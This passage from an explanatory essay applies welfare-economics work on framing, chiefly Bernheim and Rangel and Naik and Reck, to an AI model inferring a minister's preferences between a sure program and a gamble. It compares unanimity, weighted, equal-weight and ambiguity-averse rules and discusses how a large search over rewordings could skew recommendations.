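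A designer could instead assume that a choice reveals a preference if it stays the same under the milder frames. The stronger frames then provide further evidence about the employees whom even the milder frames sway. When enrollment is 40 and 80 percent under the milder frames and 10 and 95 percent under the stronger ones, 45 percent of employees are swayed only by the stronger frames. Under the milder frames, 30 percent of all employees had consistently enrolled and 15 percent had consistently refused before the stronger frames swayed them. On the designer's assumption, two thirds of this group therefore prefer to enroll, the same share as among employees whom neither set of frames sways. That makes it more reasonable to guess that two thirds of those swayed even by the milder frames prefer to enroll too. But the designer has to decide how strong a frame a genuine preference should be able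 to withstand, and can't determine that from the enrollment figures.

### Treating frames like members of a society

Few policies make everyone better off, so a government usually has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, propose treating a single person's frames in the same way. Their planner knows what she would choose under each frame, and assumes that one of the frames reveals what she *should* choose, but doesn't know which one. The planner then ranks options by

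$$w(x) = \sum_d \psi_d\,u_d(x)$$

Here $u_d(x)$ is the value of option $x$ according to the preferences she shows under frame $d$, and $\psi_d$ is the weight on that frame. The weights add up to 1. A weight can be the probability that a frame is the revealing one, or a philosophical judgment about how much that view of her welfare should count.

If she prefers $x$ to $y$ under every frame, the weighted sum also ranks $x$ higher. So weighing frames keeps the invariant rankings and adds others where frames disagree. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 2 implies that each added ranking contradicts at least one of her choices.

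A planner may not know what the weights should be, only that they lie in some set $\Psi$. Naik and Reck's *ambiguity-averse* planner judges each option by whichever weights in that set make it look worst:

$$w(x) = \min_{\psi \in \Psi} \sum_d \psi_d\,u_d(x)$$

One can imagine an "evil agent" choosing the weights after the planner has chosen an option. If the agent can choose any weighting, the planner compares options by the score each gets under its least favorable frame. This resembles John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

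Both formulas need scores from different frames to be on a common scale. The minister's choices don't provide one, as with the cake-or-death table, because they don't show whether her preference is stronger under one wording or the other. Naik and Reck suggest measuring the scores in money. This works if there is some starting point at which she is equally well off under every frame and extra money is worth the same under each. They find these conditions plausible in some cases but don't claim to have solved the general problem.

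The weights have to come from somewhere too. Naik and Reck describe several approaches:

- A planner can adopt a principle, for example that people's long-run plans are a better guide than their momentary wishes.
- Researchers can look at what experts choose, on the assumption that experts resist framing and otherwise want the same things as everyone else.
- They can ask people to choose between frames, for instance by finding out how much someone would pay to receive a nudge.
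- They can work backward from an existing policy to the weights that would justify it.

Naik and Reck conclude that all such methods "require untestable normative judgments". For example, the assumption about experts fails if people who enjoy saving are more likely to become pension experts.

### How rewording changes the average

Giving every frame an equal weight might seem to avoid these judgments. Suppose the minister's two programs have the following scores, on a scale from 0 to 10:

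| Frame | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Talks about survivors | 10 | 6 |
| Talks about deaths | 2 | 8 |

The first frame favors the sure program by 4 and the second favors the gamble by 6, so the equal-weight average favors the gamble by 1. Now suppose the assistant adds two rewordings of the first frame, with the same scores. The average becomes

$$\frac{4 + 4 + 4 - 6}{4} = 1.5$$

in favor of the sure program. The minister has revealed nothing new about what she wants, but the recommendation has changed because the assistant described the survivors in three ways and the deaths in one.

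A superhuman search could do this on an enormous scale, even if no one intended manipulation. If it produced more variations on one theme than on another, the average would shift toward the first theme. The unanimity rule doesn't have this weakness, since a rewording that leads to the same choices as an existing frame can't remove more rankings. When the unanimity rule fails, it leaves an obvious gap in the rankings, whereas an equal-weight average keeps producing recommendations that look as definite as before.

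Bernheim and Rangel recognized the problem when they considered a *preponderance* criterion, which would follow what a person ordinarily chooses and set aside the rare exceptions. They objected that an analyst can't just count choice situations, because one can multiply variations of the same frame. Naik and Reck likewise say that equal weights are not useful in general, because there is no objective population of frames to count, as there is of people. They do find equal weights natural for a person's selves in successive periods of her life, since the number of periods is fixed.

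The ambiguity-averse rule avoids the problem with duplicates, but a single bleak frame can change its recommendation. In the minister's case, the sure program's worst score is 2 and the gamble's is 6, so a planner who allows every possible weighting picks the gamble, and adding rewordings of the survivor frame doesn't change this. But suppose the search finds a bleak account of the gamble that scores the sure program at 2 and the gamble at 1. The gamble's worst score is now lower, so the planner picks the sure program. The search could then look for an even bleaker account of the sure program, and the recommendation would depend on how much searching had gone into making each program look bad.

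### Can better weights stop this?

An obvious fix is to group near-duplicates and give each group one vote. If the three survivor frames form a single group, the average favors the gamble by 1 again. The designer then has to define a duplicate. Comparing the words is not enough, because a search can express the same thought in different language. Grouping frames by the reasons they draw attention to seems better, but there is no fixed way to count reasons. "Two hundred people live" and "two hundred families keep a parent or child" could be one reason or two. If they count as two, and each favors the sure program by 4, the average favors the sure program by about 0.67.

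Another possibility is to weight each frame by how often people would meet it without the assistant. A paragraph that nobody would have read then gets no weight, so generating more of them can't change the result. If human advisers talk about survivors 70 percent of the time and deaths 30 percent of the time, the weighted average favors the sure program by $0.7(4) - 0.3(6) = 1$. If they talk about survivors less than 60 percent of the time, it favors the gamble.

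This keeps the weights out of the assistant's control, but gives that control to whoever shaped the existing mix of frames, including advertisers and political campaigns. Common frames are also not necessarily helpful. Advisers may rarely show a minister a complete table of outcomes, although she might understand that presentation best. The designer would also have to decide whether to measure the frames the minister has encountered or those the public has, and choose a date for the measurement, since assistants will write more and more of what people read.

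A more promising repair is to limit the total weight of the frames the search finds. Suppose the minister approves a short list of ordinary wordings, which together get 95 percent of the weight, and all other frames share the remaining 5 percent. Because scores run from 0 to 10, the other frames can move the comparison between two programs by at most half a point, however many of them there are. They therefore can't reverse a ranking that the ordinary wordings favor by more than about 0.53 points on average. Unlike unanimity or equal weighting, this protects moderately strong preferences from the search while still giving its findings some weight.

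The 5 percent figure is arbitrary, however, and so is the choice of wordings for the list. The cap also works only if no frame can produce an unlimited score. It lets the designer give a doubtful frame less weight instead of rejecting it outright, but the designer still has to judge how much the frame should count.

### What an assistant can do without a ranking

If the designer accepts none of these weights and the unanimity rule ranks neither program above the other, the assistant can still keep the status quo. As the discussion of Mandler's theorem showed, this could mean letting the disease run its course. The assistant must also judge what the status quo is. At the firm that Goldin and Reck studied, an employee who did nothing stayed out of the pension plan if she was hired before April 1998 and joined it if she was hired later. An assistant that left things alone would have been following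 whichever rule her employer had chosen.

The assistant could instead show the minister opposing frames side by side and let her choose. This leaves the decision with her, and the experiments on competing frames suggest it could keep either frame from dominating. But someone has to decide which frames represent each side and how strong they should be. The assistant could search equally hard for the best case for each program, but if one case were much more persuasive, the assistant would still have to decide whether to weaken that case. Showing the stronger case unchanged would be fair if the program had more in its favor, but not if the search had merely found a better trick.

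Making people choose also takes time and effort. In Naik and Reck's analysis of defaults, a planner can force people to choose by setting a default that almost nobody wants. This can be the best policy if the effort of choosing counts for little, but a planner who is sufficiently unsure how much it counts does better with a default close to what people are likely to want. The minister should probably hear both sides before deciding about 600 lives, but she wouldn't want an assistant to present both sides of every lunch order.

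More ambitiously, the assistant could help her form a preference she doesn't yet have. People often can't say what they want because they know too little about the subject, and asking again doesn't help. The assistant could explain how each program works, give examples of similar decisions, and let her find out which differences matter to her. Current systems are not very good at this. In a recent shopping benchmark, none of five frontier models exceeded 56 percent accuracy, even with five turns of conversation. The models could find suitable products, but the conversations taught the simulated shoppers little about what they wanted.

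To teach the minister, an assistant must judge what she needs to know and when she has learned enough. Teaching is also harder to evaluate than help with shopping, because a benchmark needs a correct answer and she may not have one yet. If she prefers the gamble after an hour of examples, different examples might have led her to the sure program. An assistant that could predict this would face the same problem in choosing her lessons as in wording its question.
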